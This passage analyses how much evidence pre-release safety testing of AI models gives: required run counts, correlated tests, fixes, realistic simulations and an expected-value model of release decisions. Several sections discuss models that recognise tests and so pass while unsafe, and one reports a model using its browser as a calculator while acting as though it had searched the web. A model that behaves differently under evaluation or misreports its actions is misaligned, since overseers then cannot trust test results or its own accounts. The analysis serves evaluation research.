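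Kaur concludes that below a certain failure rate no feasible test can provide enough evidence of safety, taking 100,000 runs as an illustrative limit. But a short automated test may cost less than a dollar per run, and 100,000 runs would then cost little compared with what is at stake in many release decisions. The same number of runs would be far more expensive if the model worked for hours on each one and an expert checked the result.

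Testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is low enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical systems in passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A single test system would have to run for about 525,000 years to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure at that rate. They conclude that no method available at the time, alone or in combination with others, could validate complex software to that standard.

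Developers can also get more information from each run. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched the accuracy of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of containing at least one failure.

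Importance sampling needs an altered model that produces the same failures as the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate the probability that each request in a sample will cause a failure, and measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add requests. They can use that trend to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, so it could miss a failure with a completely different cause.

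### Runs that resemble one another

The formulas treat each run as an independent chance to fail. But test writers often produce many variations of one scenario, and a model that passes the first variation will probably pass the rest. Suppose the developer runs 46 groups of ten similar tests, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. If we model the correlation with a beta-binomial distribution, the value of the 460 runs at D = 100 falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The developer would need about 660 runs in total to bring it back to 0.80.

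A common shortcut divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. In this example, that gives the equivalent of 242 independent runs, worth only 0.02. Kaur warns that the shortcut is only approximate for this purpose, and here it greatly exaggerates the loss of value.

Doubts about independence matter even more when someone needs very high confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study an assessor who can state only a few prior beliefs about some software and therefore assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Let θ be her confidence that the software has no faults, φ₂ her confidence that its runs are positively correlated, and b the highest failure rate she can accept. However many clean runs she observes, her confidence that the failure rate is below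 b cannot exceed

θ / (θ + (1 − b)·φ₂).

With θ = 0.9, φ₂ = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the limit is 94.8%. The worst case she cannot rule out is that the software's runs all succeed or all fail together, because a long record without failures then provides no more information than a single successful run.

The limit disappears if the assessor sees a few failures among many successes, because perfectly correlated runs would all succeed or all fail. Salako and Zhao therefore find that a few failures can sometimes justify more confidence in the software than no failures would. If the assessor is sure that the software has at least some small failure rate, the pessimistic prior can even make her *less* confident as runs without a failure accumulate.

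### Fixing failures as they appear

When a test reveals a failure, the developer often fixes it and continues testing instead of abandoning the release. Fixing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures it was 1,054 units, 3.6 times as long, but reaching 130 failures took almost 12 times as much testing as reaching 40. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long period of running without failure. A cautious developer may therefore need a large number of clean runs again after each fix.

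The remaining danger is then a type of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next run will reveal one. The limit stays valid however often the team checks it, so the team can stop testing as soon as the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The paper also extends the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, and to cheap automated graders that sometimes misjudge a result.

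The developer still has to choose the threshold, which should depend on how much a failure would cost and how much the model will be used. If a new type of failure would cost $1 million and customers will use the model 10,000 times before the developer replaces it, a threshold of one in 100,000 leaves an expected loss of up to about $100,000. Further testing to lower the threshold cannot be worth more than that.

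### Tests unlike real use

A test without failures supports a release only if the test resembles real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow, and a customer who lives where it snows on most days. If each test has probability ε of including the dangerous condition, the makers need about ln(1/η)/ε tests to encounter it with probability 1 − η. If snow appears in one test in 10,000, they need about 46,000 tests for a 99% chance of encountering it, even if the customer drives in snow every day.

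Srivastava also proves that with fewer tests, no method of estimating the risk from test results can be accurate for every possible model. This is a worst-case result, so a developer with good reason to think the dangerous condition is harmless can still make a reasonable decision, but that reason has to come from somewhere other than the test.

A model may be able to tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked separate instances of GPT-5.2 to classify records of the model's behaviour as tests or real use. The instances labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

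A model that can recognise a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, finds that different measures of test awareness are only weakly related, so a high score on one does not show how much evidence a test record without failures provides. But OpenAI says that test awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural evaluations.

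To make tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled similar shares of the simulated and real conversations as tests. Their forecasts of how often a failure would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was much too low. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

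Realistic tests also contain few dangerous situations. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of it including one is about 10%. Developers therefore have to choose between stress tests, which provoke failures more often but are easy to recognise as tests, and realistic tests, which need far more runs.

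### Failures that the test cannot detect

We can include all these problems in the release calculation with one more number. Suppose that a share u of unsafe models would never fail the test, because they recognise it or because it omits the conditions in which they fail. The chance that an unsafe model passes is then u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n, which never falls below u. If the default is to release,

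EVSI = πD(1 − u)(1 − (1 − p)^n),

and if the default is to withhold,

EVSI = (1 − π)W − πD[u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n],

or zero if that is negative. The table again uses p = 0.01.

| Undetectable share | D = 5, 100 runs | D = 5, no limit on runs | D = 100, 459 runs | D = 100, no limit on runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.801 | 0.900 |
| 5% | 0.301 | 0.475 | 0.306 | 0.400 |
| 10% | 0.285 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |
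| 20% | 0.254 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

At D = 5, an undetectable share of 10% reduces the value of the test by 10%, because the developer still benefits from every unsafe model it catches. At D = 100, the same share makes the test worthless at any size, because a clean record can justify a release only if the undetectable share, u, is below τ, which is 9% here. Even if u is 5%, no test at D = 100 is worth its cost when each run costs 0.001.

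A developer that assumes u is zero when it is actually 10% will release the model after 459 clean runs and end up 0.19 worse off on average than if it had withheld the model without a test.

The choice between stress tests and realistic ones also depends on u. Suppose a stress test misses 10% of unsafe models and makes the rest fail in 1% of runs, while a realistic simulation misses only 2% but makes the rest fail in just one run in 10,000. At D = 100, the stress test has no value, and the simulation starts to have value after about 26,400 clean runs. At D = 5, the stress test is the better choice for most budgets because it catches most unsafe models within a few hundred runs.

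Kaur recommends measuring how well a test works by trying it on a reference model known to be dangerous. This can be worth more than any number of extra runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test can't detect danger in any model, and that it otherwise works perfectly. At D = 100, the test alone is worth nothing, because the developer would withhold the model even after a clean record. If the developer could first find out whether the test works, it would run it 459 times in the 90% of cases where it does, for an expected value of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 before costs.

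A reference model can't reveal every weakness in a test, though. If the new model recognises tests and the reference model doesn't, the developer will overestimate how often the test catches danger and trust a clean record too much.
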